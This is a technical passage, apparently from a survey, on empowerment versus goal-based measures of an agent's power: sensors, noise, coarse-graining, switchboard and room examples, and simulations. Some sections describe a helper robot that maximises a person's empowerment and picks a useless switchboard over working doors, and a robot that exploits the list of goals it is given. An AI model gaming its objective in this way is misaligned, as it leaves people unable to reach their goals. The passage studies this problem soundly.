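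When rewards are proportional to position and speed, the value of a state with one controllable direction is 0.80√(GP), so doubling the reward per unit of position has the same effect as doubling the position reading. Rescaling a sensor at fixed noise therefore satisfies the substitution claim for such states. The equivalence fails with several controllable directions, because empowerment can then be higher for the puck, while the value under proportional rewards is always higher for the slider.

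The noise level does not affect the average value of proportional rewards, because errors in either direction cancel. But physical noise makes an agent less likely to hit a narrow target. It therefore limits the agent's ability to achieve some goals and not others, while lowering empowerment in both cases.

### Forces, samples and noise in practice

Jung and colleagues chose a short list of actions for each simulated machine. The pendulum had five possible forces, which gave 125 three-step sequences. The bicycle also had five actions, which shifted the rider's weight or turned the handlebar. To estimate each state's empowerment, the researchers sampled 200 outcomes for every sequence and compared each outcome with all the sequences that might have produced it. They used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts by giving every sequence the same probability and repeatedly raises the probability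 of those with distinctive outcomes.

With 125 sequences, this takes about three million comparisons per round for a single state. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) considers the method too computationally demanding for a robot to use while operating.

Sampling errors can affect behaviour. The controller balanced an upright bicycle that was starting to tip one way at 20 degrees a second, but failed in the mirror-image case. With more samples, it succeeded in both.

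The simulations were deterministic, so the team added Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.01 for the pendulum and 0.001 for the bicycle. They warn that too little noise gives every state a score close to the maximum, while too much makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart. They could only set the noise, step length and horizon together by trial and error. The pendulum's noise had the same variance for angle and speed, so a difference of 0.1 radians counted as much as a difference of 0.1 radians per second.

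For the acrobot, a two-part robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar, the choice of actions nearly specified the goal. Full force in either direction was enough to swing it up but not to balance it. The team added a third action, "balance", taken from a controller designed to hold the handstand and useful only very near it. The acrobot then swung up and balanced by maximizing empowerment. Such a machine can apply intermediate forces, but the list included only those that a handstand requires. The acrobot experiment is therefore weaker evidence that empowerment finds the handstand by itself than the pendulum experiment is that it finds the upright position, because none of the pendulum's actions were designed for balancing.

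Linear methods don't need a list of forces, but they do need a point at which to measure sensitivity, usually zero force. They can't represent the gate, whose position jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. They would also give 0 bits to a sticky drawer that moves freely once the push is hard enough. Chung and colleagues measure sensitivity around whatever planned action sequence gives the highest capacity. With their method, a simulated one-legged hopper recovered from a fall and settled into a crouch. The crouch scored higher than standing straight, which surprised them. The older method, which measures sensitivity at zero force, failed to stabilise the hopper.

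Other researchers let a neural network find a representation in which the channel is linear. In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to encode observations and action sequences as vectors and to predict the final observation from them. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) uses a similar design and assumes unit noise in the encoded space. The scale of the encoding then sets the units. Zhao and colleagues' training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and prediction, but neither determines how far apart two encodings should be when the difference between them matters to the robot.

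The water-filling formula printed in both papers and in the survey by Salge and colleagues also uses singular values where it should use their squares. Software that followed the printed formula would calculate a break-even budget of 4 for the slider and the puck, instead of 12.

### Keeping only some action sequences

A longer horizon can produce too many action sequences to check, so some methods keep only a few. *Impoverished empowerment*, described in the survey by Salge and colleagues, keeps the short sequences that contribute most to a state's empowerment, then extends them from their endpoints. If several sequences lead to the same place, it keeps only one. Without noise, the method does not favour widely separated endpoints over neighbouring ones, so a little noise helps it keep a more varied set.

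For their block world, Salge and colleagues tried random sequences and counted the different end states they found. If a random sequence reaches end state s with probability p(s), the expected number found in m tries is approximately

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))ᵐ]

This method never overestimates empowerment in a deterministic world, but it can rank states in the wrong order. Suppose one state has six end states that random sequences reach equally often. Another has ten, but 91 per cent of random sequences lead to the same one, and 1 per cent lead to each of the others. The second state has more empowerment, 3.32 bits against 2.58. Yet 20 tries reach, on average, 5.8 different end states from the first state and 2.6 from the second, so the first ranks higher. With 200 tries, the averages are 6.0 and 8.8, and the order is correct.

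The smaller count is a fair measure of what the agent can do on purpose if the agent knows only the sequences it has tried. But if the limit exists only to save the analyst's time, the count gives too little weight to outcomes that are hard to find by accident, even when the agent could reach them easily.

### Many bits in a tiny ball

Without noise, empowerment can be very high even if all the outcomes are almost in the same place. Ji and colleagues proved this with the same kind of world they used for lopsided rewards, where each of K skills leads to its own target and the information is γ log K, but they put all the targets within a ball of radius ε.

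They then consider rewards that change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Any two targets in the ball are at most 2ε apart, so the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2γε. This bound doesn't depend on K. With a continuous range of targets, the information is unlimited, but the bound is still 2γε.

For example, suppose 1,024 targets lie in a ball with a radius of one millimetre, γ is 0.9, and distance is measured in metres. The agent has 9 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill can change the expected reward by at most 0.0018. An agent that can choose between two rooms ten metres apart has only 0.9 bits, but its choice can change the expected reward by up to 9.

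The finite version is possible because empowerment counts any two distinguishable targets as separate outcomes, however close they are. Independent rewards also treat them as separate, since the rewards at neighbouring points can differ completely. If goals change smoothly with position, the goal distribution must instead give nearby outcomes similar rewards.

Adding sensor noise with a standard deviation of one centimetre reverses the order. The 1,024 targets then provide less than 0.01 bits, while the two rooms still provide almost 0.9. If the robot's sensor really has errors of that size, the noise describes what the robot can tell apart. If the analyst added the noise to an exact simulation, it reflects the analyst's judgement that a millimetre doesn't matter. That judgement might not suit a watchmaker's robot. If its rewards can change by 1,000 units per metre, the largest possible difference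 in reward within the ball rises from 0.0018 to 1.8.

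## Sensors and coarse-graining: which differences count as outcomes

Noise makes nearby outcomes hard to tell apart. A sensor can also merge outcomes that are far apart or leave out part of the world. The substitution claim holds in full for sensors in deterministic worlds, where changing the sensor has the same effect on the ranking as changing the list of outcomes over which goals are evenly spread.

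### Merging readings

Suppose an analyst replaces a detailed reading Y with a coarser one, Y′, that depends only on Y. For example, Y might be the tile a robot stands on and Y′ the column that tile belongs to. For any way of choosing the actions, the information in the detailed reading splits into two parts:

I(A; Y) = I(A; Y′) + I(A; Y | Y′)

The last term is the extra information about the action that an observer who knows the coarse reading would gain from the detailed one. It can't be negative, so the coarse reading never carries more information about the action than the detailed one, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. Since this holds for every way of choosing the actions, it also holds for the capacity. Merging readings can therefore only lower empowerment or leave it unchanged.

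Leaving an object out of the sensor can lower empowerment more in some states than in others. Klyubin and colleagues simulated an agent on an infinite grid with a box that it could push, and calculated its five-step empowerment. When the sensor included the positions of both the agent and the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits far from the box and rose to 7.79 bits close to it. When the sensor included only the agent's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits in every cell. Leaving out the box therefore lowers empowerment by up to 1.86 bits near the box and has no effect far from it. If the box is too heavy to push, leaving it out has no effect anywhere, because the agent can't affect where it ends up.

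The cells near the box are better starting points for an agent that wants the box in a particular place, but not for one that only wants to be in a particular place itself.

If each coarse reading combines at most m detailed ones, merging lowers a state's empowerment by at most log₂ m bits, because the discarded detail can't hold more information than that. Merging can therefore reverse the order of two states only if their empowerment originally differed by less than log₂ m bits.

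### Four spots or two rooms

A building has two rooms, a kitchen and a study, with four spots in each. From state A, an agent can reach any of the four spots in the kitchen but none in the study. From state B, it can reach one spot in the kitchen and one in the study. The result of each action is certain.

If the sensor gives the exact spot, A has four outcomes and B has two. If it gives only the room, A has one outcome and B still has two. Changing only the sensor therefore reverses the order of A and B.

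The same reversal occurs with goals. Let the goal be to reach a random target. With equal weight on each spot, the agent's attainment is

Σ over the 8 spots of 1/8 × (1 if the agent can reach the spot, 0 if not)

which is 4/8 from A and 2/8 from B. With equal weight on each room, where any spot in the room will do, it is

Σ over the 2 rooms of 1/2 × (1 if the agent can reach the room, 0 if not)

which is 1/2 from A and 1 from B.

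| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, counting spots | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Attainment, equal weight per spot | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Average best reward, independent uniform reward per spot | 0.800 | 0.667 |
| Empowerment, counting rooms | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Attainment, equal weight per room | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Average best reward, independent uniform reward per room | 0.500 | 0.667 |

In any deterministic world, not just this building, each sensor has a matching goal distribution that gives each of its readings an independent uniform reward. This is the single rule that the substitution claim requires. Goals can be spread evenly only over a specified list of outcomes, and the sensor determines that list. When results are uncertain, the match fails whichever sensor is used, for the reason that the Low, Middle and High rooms illustrate.

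Merging the four kitchen spots amounts to assuming that they always have the same reward, while keeping them separate amounts to assuming that their rewards are unrelated. Many goals fall between these extremes, and a sensor that either merges two spots or separates them can't represent those goals. For example, a guest may mainly want to be in the kitchen but also prefer the seat by the window. Suppose the spots have Gaussian rewards with equal variance, correlated by ρ within a room and independent between rooms. The best reward then averages 1.03√(1 − ρ) from A and 0.56 from B, so A is better until ρ reaches about 0.70.

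### Finer detail as extra weight

A sensor can be more precise in some places than in others. Suppose the sensor on the nine-tile floor reports the exact tile within the north-east block of four, but only "elsewhere" for the other five tiles. In one step, a robot in the north-east corner can produce three different readings, so it has 1.58 bits of empowerment. A robot in the south-west corner always gets "elsewhere", so it has 0 bits. If the sensor is instead precise in the south-west block, the scores swap.

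When the sensor reports the exact tile, the two corners tie at every horizon because the floor is symmetrical. The matching goals are symmetrical too. A sensor that resolves one corner in more detail breaks the tie in that corner's favour. If each of the five possible readings is equally likely to be the target, attainment is 3/5 from the north-east corner and 1/5 from the south-west. The four detailed tiles each get a fifth of the weight, while the other five tiles share the remaining fifth.

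The placement of the boundary between sensor readings affects empowerment even when the number of readings stays the same. Suppose one heater can bring its room to 19 or 21 degrees, and another can bring its room to 15 or 17. A sensor that reports only whether the temperature is above 20 gives the first heater 1 bit of empowerment and the second 0. A threshold of 16 reverses the scores. People who care only whether a room is warm enough would reverse their preference in the same way if their standard of "warm enough" changed.

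Some goal distributions still match no sensor. A sensor that separates the north-east corner from the rest of the floor corresponds to two equally weighted goals, being in the corner and being out of it, so it can't represent a preference for the corner. A robot bolted to the corner tile has 0 bits of empowerment under every sensor, so its empowerment is never higher than that of a free robot at the centre. But if the goal is to be in that corner after one step, the bolted robot is better off, because the free robot can't get there in time.

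A finite number of tiles can also be grouped into sensor readings in only a finite number of ways. For nine tiles there are 21,147 groupings, so there are at most that many rankings, whereas the weights in a goal distribution can vary continuously.

### Splitting one state into several

An analyst can also make a description finer by splitting one state into several, which may not change what the agent can control. For example, a model that records only that a delivery arrived could be revised to also record whether the van was red or blue.

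Ji and colleagues wanted rewards whose effect on an agent would stay the same after such a change. Their example starts with two states whose rewards are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2. A skill leads to the first state with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, so the variance of its expected reward across reward functions is 2p₁² + 2p₂².

Now split each state into two versions, and let every skill divide its probability equally between them. If each version has an independent reward with a variance of 4, the variance of the expected reward is

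4 × [(p₁/2)² + (p₁/2)² + (p₂/2)² + (p₂/2)²] = 2p₁² + 2p₂²

and nothing has changed. If every state had a reward variance of 1 both before and after the split, the result would fall from p₁² + p₂² to half of that. The average of two independent rewards varies less than a single reward, so the individual rewards must vary more to make up for it.

This is the purpose of the weights b in their adaptation theorem, where the variance of a state's reward is 1/b. The weights form an explicit *reference distribution*, which assigns each state a share of the world. In the example, each state has a share of 1/2 before the split, and each version has a share of 1/4 afterwards.

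A uniform reference distribution handles this case only because both states split into the same number of versions. If the analyst splits only the first state, a uniform distribution over the three resulting states gives each a share of 1/3 and a variance of 3, so the variance of the expected reward becomes 1.5p₁² + 3p₂². To keep it at 2p₁² + 2p₂², the shares must be 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The analyst therefore has to know which states are versions of the same original state, and the list of states doesn't contain that information.

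The reference distribution is a judgement about how much of the world each entry in the list represents. It is part of the goal distribution, and stating it explicitly prevents the rewards from changing whenever somebody changes the list.

Empowerment doesn't need a reference distribution for this kind of split. If the agent can't influence which version occurs, the version reveals nothing more about its actions, and the data-processing inequality becomes an equality. POWER with independent rewards is more fragile. Compare two states:

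- From P, the agent reliably gets whichever of two outcomes it picks.
- From Q, it gets the outcome it picks nine times in ten and the other one the rest of the time.

P has 1 bit of empowerment and Q has 0.53. With independent uniform rewards, P has a value of 0.667 and Q has 0.633. Splitting each of P's outcomes into two versions, chosen by a coin toss, leaves P's empowerment at 1 bit but lowers its value to 0.617, below Q's. This added detail in the description reverses the goal-based ranking but not the empowerment ranking.

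If the agent can choose the version, however, P has four outcomes and 2 bits of empowerment. Even with the variances that Ji and colleagues use, the average best reward rises from 0.80 to 2.06. Their rule protects against differences that the agent can't control, but someone still has to decide whether the differences it can control are worth anything, as with the four spots in the kitchen.

### A record of every action

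The finest description would include everything the agent has done. Suppose every state offers the same m actions and contains a complete log of past actions. Then two different action sequences never lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree in which every state branches into m new ones.

If all the states in this tree have independent rewards from the same distribution, the tree beyond one state looks statistically the same as the tree beyond any other. An optimal agent can expect the same value from each of them, so POWER is equal everywhere. Empowerment is equal everywhere too, as it is whenever the sensor records every past action. There are mⁿ sequences of n actions, so

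Eₙ(s) = log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m

On the nine-tile floor, two-step empowerment is 2 log₂ 5 = 4.64 bits at every tile. It is also 4.64 bits for a robot in a locked cell if the log records the steps the robot tries to take.

Having a logger in only one place can reverse a ranking. Over two steps, a robot at the centre of the floor, which has no logger, can reach nine tiles and has 3.17 bits. A robot in the locked cell, which has a logger, can't move but can produce 25 different records, so it has 4.64 bits and ranks first. If the logger breaks, the robot in the cell has 0 bits.

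If goals are spread evenly over the nine tiles and 25 records, the cell ranks above the floor, as it does with the logger. The robot in the cell can achieve 25 of the 34 goals, and the robot on the floor can achieve nine. If the records don't matter, the only goals are the nine tiles and the cell, and the robot on the floor can achieve nine of those ten.

A passive record removes every advantage of one position over another only if each log has its own reward. If the rewards depend only on the tile, the log affects neither the agent's moves nor its goals, and POWER ranks the tiles as it did before. An independent reward for every log describes an agent that might want any history, such as stepping north, then south, then north again. The tie is correct for these unusual goals, because the agent can perform its favourite sequence equally well from anywhere.

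However, real environments also contain logs, such as security camera footage and footprints. If a world is deterministic and its steps can be run backwards, an observer can already work out what the agent did from a sufficiently detailed final state, except where two actions have the same effect. Making a model of such a world more realistic therefore pushes both measures towards a tie.

A perfect log would keep recording a robot's choices even after the robot was crushed, so being crushed would not reduce its empowerment. A camera can't do this, because a crushed robot leaves no more footprints to record. But when the robot works and the camera is good, someone must still decide how much the recording matters.

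Giving simple goals more weight would probably help us decide, since most goals that depend on a long record take a long time to describe. But some goals about the record are very simple, such as "always step north", and the simple goals about tiles may not outweigh them.

### Seven switches and four doors

The log shows how a useless record can raise a score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a theorem about a more practical case, in which a robot must decide how to help a person. The person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to be in one of the rooms. There is also a board of seven on-off switches that affect nothing else. The robot can either make the switches work and keep the doors shut, or make the doors work and freeze the switches.

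They score the person's empowerment over three steps, with the whole path as the outcome. If the board responds, the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the board, although this leaves all four goals out of reach.

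With N rooms, m switches and T steps, the board scores T log₂(m + 1) and the doors score log₂(NT + 1). By the theorem, the board scores higher whenever there are at least N + 1 switches, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. With four rooms and three steps, two switches are enough, since they allow 27 paths and NT + 1 is only 13.

The board has more empowerment than the doors even if the sensor reads only the final state instead of the whole path. Three steps can produce any pattern with at most three switches flipped. There are 64 such patterns, so the board's empowerment is 6 bits. With the doors, the final state can only be one of the four rooms or the hub, which gives 2.32 bits.

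A sensor that gives only the person's location does reverse the order:

| Outcome | Board responds | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Full path | 9.00 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Final state | 6.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Path of locations | 0 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Final location | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Rooms the person can reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

To choose this sensor, the designer has to know that the person's goals concern rooms and not switches. That is less than knowing the goal itself, or even how likely the person is to want each room. But it is still knowledge about goals, and if the designer is wrong, the sensor does harm. If one of the switches turns on a lamp that the person needs, a robot using the location sensor assigns no value to letting the person reach that switch.

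Ignoring the switches also fixes only this case. If eight chairs in the hub replace the board, and the person can move to any chair or stay put at each step, the path of locations has 8³ possibilities and the score is back to 9 bits. The designer then has to merge the chairs into one location as well.

A general repair would merge all the outcomes that no candidate goal distinguishes. The sensor's reading would then be the room the person ends up in, or "none of the rooms". In a deterministic world, empowerment with this sensor counts the goals the person can attain, plus one if the person can also attain none. The extra one can produce a tie between a person who can attain either of two goals but can't miss both and a person who can attain one goal or miss it, but it can't rank a person with fewer attainable goals above a person with more. However, the designer needs the full list of candidate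 goals to build this sensor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start from such a list in their goal-based measure and warn that a robot maximising that measure can exploit the choice of list.

They argue that the mismatch is likely to arise in any rich environment, because human goals are few and coarse. For example, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. The theorem proves only that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large, since the board is useless by construction.

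### Choosing the parts to control

The recent paper *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds this kind of selection into the formula with a *sensor matrix* C, which picks out what the agent seeks to control. C turns the state x, a list of numbers, into the reading y = Cx. If C is the identity matrix, the reading is the full state.

Suppose that the state consists of an angle and a speed. In one situation, a unit of force changes the angle by 2 and the speed by 1. In another, it changes the angle by 1 and the speed by 2. With a power budget of 1 and unit noise, the scores are:

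| Sensor matrix | Reading | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 0) | Angle | 1.16 bits | 0.50 bits |
| (0 1) | Speed | 0.50 bits | 1.16 bits |
| Identity | Both | 1.29 bits | 1.29 bits |

An agent whose rewards depend only on the angle should prefer the first situation, and one whose rewards depend only on the speed should prefer the second. The entries of C can also be between 0 and 1, which has the same effect as changing the units of one component while the noise stays fixed.

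In both of the paper's experiments, the sensor selects only an angle. It registers a pendulum's position on the circle but not its speed, and the heading of each member of a simulated flock but not its location. When every member of the flock maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The paper contrasts this with earlier simulations in which agents maximised the number of different views they could have of their neighbours, and which produced a flock that stayed together and moved in one direction. This suggests that the sensor matters, though the simulations also differed in their actions and methods of calculation.

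The paper treats the sensor as one of several parameters that define "a continuous family of microscopic objectives". This description is fair, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sensor does not affect the agent's objective.

Older experiments also involved this choice, though less visibly. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues studied a pole hinged to a moving cart, a standard control problem in which the usual task is to keep the pole upright. An agent that maximised its empowerment balanced the pole, and they emphasised that nobody had given it this task. But their sensor measured only the pole's angle, in 101 equal bins, and not the cart's position.

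Once the pole leans too far to recover, the agent can no longer affect its final angle, so empowerment is zero. The agent can still drive the cart back and forth, so a sensor that included the cart's position would give these states a positive score. A sensor that measured only the cart's position might give upright and fallen poles nearly the same score, because the pole weighs a tenth as much as the cart. The angle sensor therefore determined which variable the agent would try to keep under control. The preference for an upright pole came from the physics rather than the sensor, so the experiment is still evidence that empowerment can find a useful state without a target.

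Empowerment can also be used to choose the sensor. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors with empowerment as the measure of fitness. Each sensor compared the strength of a signal at up to 20 points around the agent, and lost 0.001 of fitness for every point it used. Near the source of the signal, the best sensors roughly tracked the agent's position, but further away they tracked only its direction from the source.

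By the data-processing inequality, extra detail never lowers empowerment, so without the limit or the penalty, maximising empowerment gives no reason to ignore anything. With either one, it favours sensors for whatever the agent can influence. In their 2005 companion paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of an animal that lives in the dark but can produce a flash that it can see. Evolution guided by empowerment would preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash was useful. For the same reason, a sensor chosen to maximise empowerment would keep all seven switches on the board in view unless the penalty for seeing them was high enough.

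## How often empowerment disagrees with measures that name goals

The switchboard and most of the other examples so far were built to make empowerment and goal-based measures disagree, so they don't show how often the measures disagree in general. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who designed the switchboard, also compared the measures in 50,000 random states. Empowerment and a measure that treats every outcome as an equally likely goal ranked about one pair of these states in five in opposite orders. Psychologists have separately tested which kind of measure describes how people choose.

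### From attainment to empowerment

Consider a person who pursues one goal from a list of N, and an observer who knows the list but not which goal the person has. Every goal is equally likely, and no path can meet two goals at once. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that four quantities always come in this order:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the actions ≤ empowerment

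*Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the path the world takes. It measures how much the observer learns about the goal on average by watching, and it can't exceed the observer's initial uncertainty, log₂ N. The information from the actions is the directed information from actions to path, calculated for the way this person actually behaves. Empowerment here is the closed-loop capacity, with the whole path as the outcome.

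Suppose the person is equally likely to want a green light or a red one, and always sets the dial to the end that makes that colour most likely. In the Low room, where the chance of green runs from 0 to 1/2, the person gets green half the time when they want green and always gets red when they want red. Average attainment is therefore 3/4, the same as in the High and Middle rooms.

The floor comes from a guess. The observer guesses that the person wanted whichever colour appeared, and this is right whenever the person succeeds, so it is wrong only a quarter of the time. Somebody who guesses that well can't still be completely uncertain. Fano's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, makes this exact. If the guess is wrong with probability e, the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most

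h(e) + e log₂(N − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The h(e) term covers the doubt about whether the guess is right. The other term covers the doubt about which of the remaining N − 1 goals is the true one if the guess is wrong. Subtracting the total from log₂ N gives the floor, which is zero if attainment is no better than chance. With two goals, N − 1 is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the floor is 1 − h(1/4) = 0.189 bits in all three rooms.

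Revelation can't exceed the information from the actions, because the goal affects the world only through what the person does. It can be lower if the actions vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. Somebody who sets the Low room's dial by tossing a coin reveals no goal, although their actions still send 0.311 bits to the light.

The information from the actions can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of behaving, including the person's own.

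| Room | Average attainment | Floor | Revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.750 | 0.189 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.322 bits |
| High | 0.750 | 0.189 bits | 0.311 bits | 0.322 bits |
| Middle | 0.750 | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits |

A person who responds to each goal in a fixed way adds no randomness of their own, so here the information from the actions equals revelation. The floor gives the three rooms the same score, but revelation already ranks the Middle room last. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring information instead of success.

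Only the floor requires equally likely goals. The other two inequalities hold for any weights, and some weights make revelation equal empowerment. If the person in the Low room wants green two times in five, revelation rises to 0.322 bits, the same as empowerment. The same is possible from any state if each "goal" stands for a complete plan of action and the plans are weighted by the source distribution. Empowerment is therefore the most that any goal distribution could reveal from a given state. But the weights that achieve this differ from state to state.

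*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) counts empowerment as free of any prior and faults POWER for needing one. It also faults POWER for confusing control with luck, since a state that rewards the agent whatever it does has high POWER. The chain of inequalities supports the point about priors, in the sense that empowerment limits revelation under every prior. The paper also objects that a loss of empowerment doesn't show what a person can still attain "by their own lights". The chain supports this objection too, because it puts no minimum on attainment. For example, the useless switchboard had 9 bits of empowerment, while the other three quantities were zero.

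### Limits on both sides

The floor is an increasing function of individual power, the measure that Heitzig and Potham built from attainment:

individual power = log₂ of the sum of (attainment of g)^ζ over all goals g

The exponent ζ, which gives more weight to reliable success, is at least 1 in the chain. Raising a probability to a power greater than 1 makes it smaller, so a higher exponent lowers the floor but keeps it valid. In the Low room, setting ζ = 2 lowers the floor from 0.189 to 0.046 bits.

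Individual power can be well above empowerment. Heitzig and Potham proved that individual power is at least as high as empowerment when ζ = 1 in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal and the person chooses perfectly. In this case, average attainment gives both a lower bound on empowerment (the floor) and an upper bound (individual power).

Empowerment and evenly weighted goals therefore cannot disagree about some pairs of states. With five outcomes, a state with an average attainment of 0.40 has at most log₂(5 × 0.40) = 1 bit of empowerment, while one with an average attainment of 0.75 has at least 1.01 bits, so both measures must rank the second state higher. The two can disagree only when the states' average attainments are close enough for their ranges of possible empowerment to overlap, though these ranges are wide.

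### Controls that lead to the wrong outcome

A control panel might have one button for heat and one for cold. Nine times in ten, the panel does what the chosen button's label says. Otherwise it shuts down, whichever button the person pressed. The observer learns the person's goal completely when the panel works and nothing when it shuts down, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now an electrician swaps the wires, but the person keeps pressing the button labelled with what they want. Whenever the panel works, it does the opposite of what the label says. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten, because a cold room now means the person wanted heat.

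| Controls | Revelation | Attainment of each goal | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 | 0.531 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that no amount of revelation can guarantee any attainment, however many goals there are. If pursuing one goal never achieves another by accident, a rewiring that moves every goal to a different outcome reduces every attainment to zero but leaves revelation unchanged.

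Swapping the wires leaves the panel's empowerment at 0.9 bits. It doesn't change POWER either, because an ideally competent agent would notice the problem and press the other button. Attainment falls to zero only because the person keeps pressing the same button out of habit. The goals are equally likely before and after the swap, so the example is evidence about how a measure treats people's actual behaviour, not about a goal distribution hidden in empowerment. An exchangeable goal distribution would also produce a measure that doesn't depend on the names of outcomes.

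The problem has practical consequences for monitoring. The paper offers another floor, for goals that may overlap, which an operator could estimate from records of how people use a system. It compares P, the rate at which people achieve the goal they are pursuing, with q, the rate at which an outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal:

revelation ≥ P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

For both versions of the panel, q is 0.45. The working panel has P = 0.9 and a floor of 0.65 bits. The swapped panel has P = 0 and a floor of 0.86 bits, which is higher because constant failure is even further from chance. An operator who tracked only the floor would conclude that the swapped panel was better. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that the sign of P − q shows whether people are doing better or worse than chance.

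### Fifty thousand random states

The same researchers also compared the measures in states that nobody had designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person chooses one of eight actions, which leads in one step to one of five outcomes. Each action has its own random probabilities for the five outcomes, with every way of dividing the probability equally likely. The outcomes are also the goals, and the person always picks the action most likely to reach the current goal.

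The exponent in this test is 1, so the floor ranks the states by the average chance of reaching a random target. This is the attainment measure that matches empowerment exactly in deterministic worlds.

The four quantities came in the predicted order in every state. From smallest to largest, their averages were 0.274 bits for the floor, 0.497 for revelation, 0.585 for empowerment and 1.228 for individual power, about twice the average for empowerment.

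The researchers compared rankings within each environment using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.58 means that the scores agree on 79 per cent of pairs and disagree on 21 per cent.

| Scores compared | Average τ | Pairs in opposite orders | Same best state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.751 | 12% | 57.8% |
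| Revelation and the floor | 0.619 | 19% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.581 | 21% | not given |

Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would share a best state 2 per cent of the time, so these rates show substantial agreement. When two measures picked different best states, each measure's pick usually still ranked near the top on the other. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above 96 per cent of states on revelation, and the state with the highest revelation ranked above 98 per cent on empowerment.

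Noise explains most of what the observer fails to learn. The observer starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of this, 1.687 bits remain because different actions can lead to the same outcome. Another 0.138 bits remain because, in a third of the states, one action is the best choice for two goals, so even an observer who saw the action couldn't tell which of the two goals the person had.

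Agreement was lower in larger worlds. The τ between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. With five outcomes, τ rose to 0.809 when each action tended to concentrate its probability on a few outcomes. This fits the finding that the two measures match exactly in deterministic worlds.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless switches to inflate empowerment, and the wires are not swapped. Adding useless switches or swapping the wires could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The set-up also removes most of the settings that caused reversals in earlier sections. There is only one step, so every measure has the same horizon and the agent has nothing to react to. The sensor also distinguishes exactly the outcomes that the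 goals distinguish.

The test may exaggerate disagreement because all the states in an environment come from the same random process. Many of them are nearly equal, so small differences between measures can easily reverse their order. Choices between very different situations could produce fewer reversals. The figure of 21 per cent describes these random states and isn't an estimate for robots or people.

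The three-room example proves that no goal distribution always matches empowerment in noisy worlds, but it leaves open whether a mismatch requires very unusual probabilities. In the simulation, the most natural candidate, equal weight on every outcome, regularly fails to match empowerment even with ordinary random probabilities. The researchers tried no other goal distribution, so the simulation doesn't show how well the best possible candidate would do. Independent rewards for each outcome might match empowerment more often, as they did for worlds X and Y.

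### Choosing a room before the coin appears

People sometimes have to choose a position before they know what they will want from it. *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. The paper tests this definition on 71 people with a game about collecting gold.

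Each room in the game is a three-by-three grid with a particular set of actions, some of which have several possible endpoints. Participants chose which of two rooms they would rather be in before a coin appeared in one of the outer cells, with equal probability. They knew that the experimenter would then use the best action available, so their own skill made no difference. Each person made 132 of these choices, with the pairs drawn from 12 rooms.

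The best room depends on what the player tries to maximise. Modirshanechi and colleagues proved that three objectives lead to three different measures of control:

- Maximising the expected reward means preferring the room with more distinct actions.
- Maximising the chance of a guaranteed reward means preferring the room with more cells that an action is certain to reach.
- Maximising the chance that a reward is possible at all means preferring the room with more cells that an action might reach.

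Two simple rooms show the difference. In the "sure" room, each of two actions always leads to its own cell. In the "spread" room, each of two actions leads at random to one of two cells, so four of the eight outer cells are possible endpoints.

| Score | Sure room | Spread room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of coins collected | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the coin lands in a cell the player is certain to reach | 1/4 | 0 |
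| Chance that the coin lands in a cell the player might reach | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Empowerment ties here, as the expected reward does, because the endpoint always reveals which of the two actions the player took.

To cover all three objectives, the researchers introduced an adjustable measure called *degree-ℓ empowerment*. It starts with the best available chance of reaching each cell, then uses the number ℓ to change how much certainty counts, and combines the results across cells. One sum that behaves this way is

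sum over cells of (best chance of reaching the cell)^ℓ

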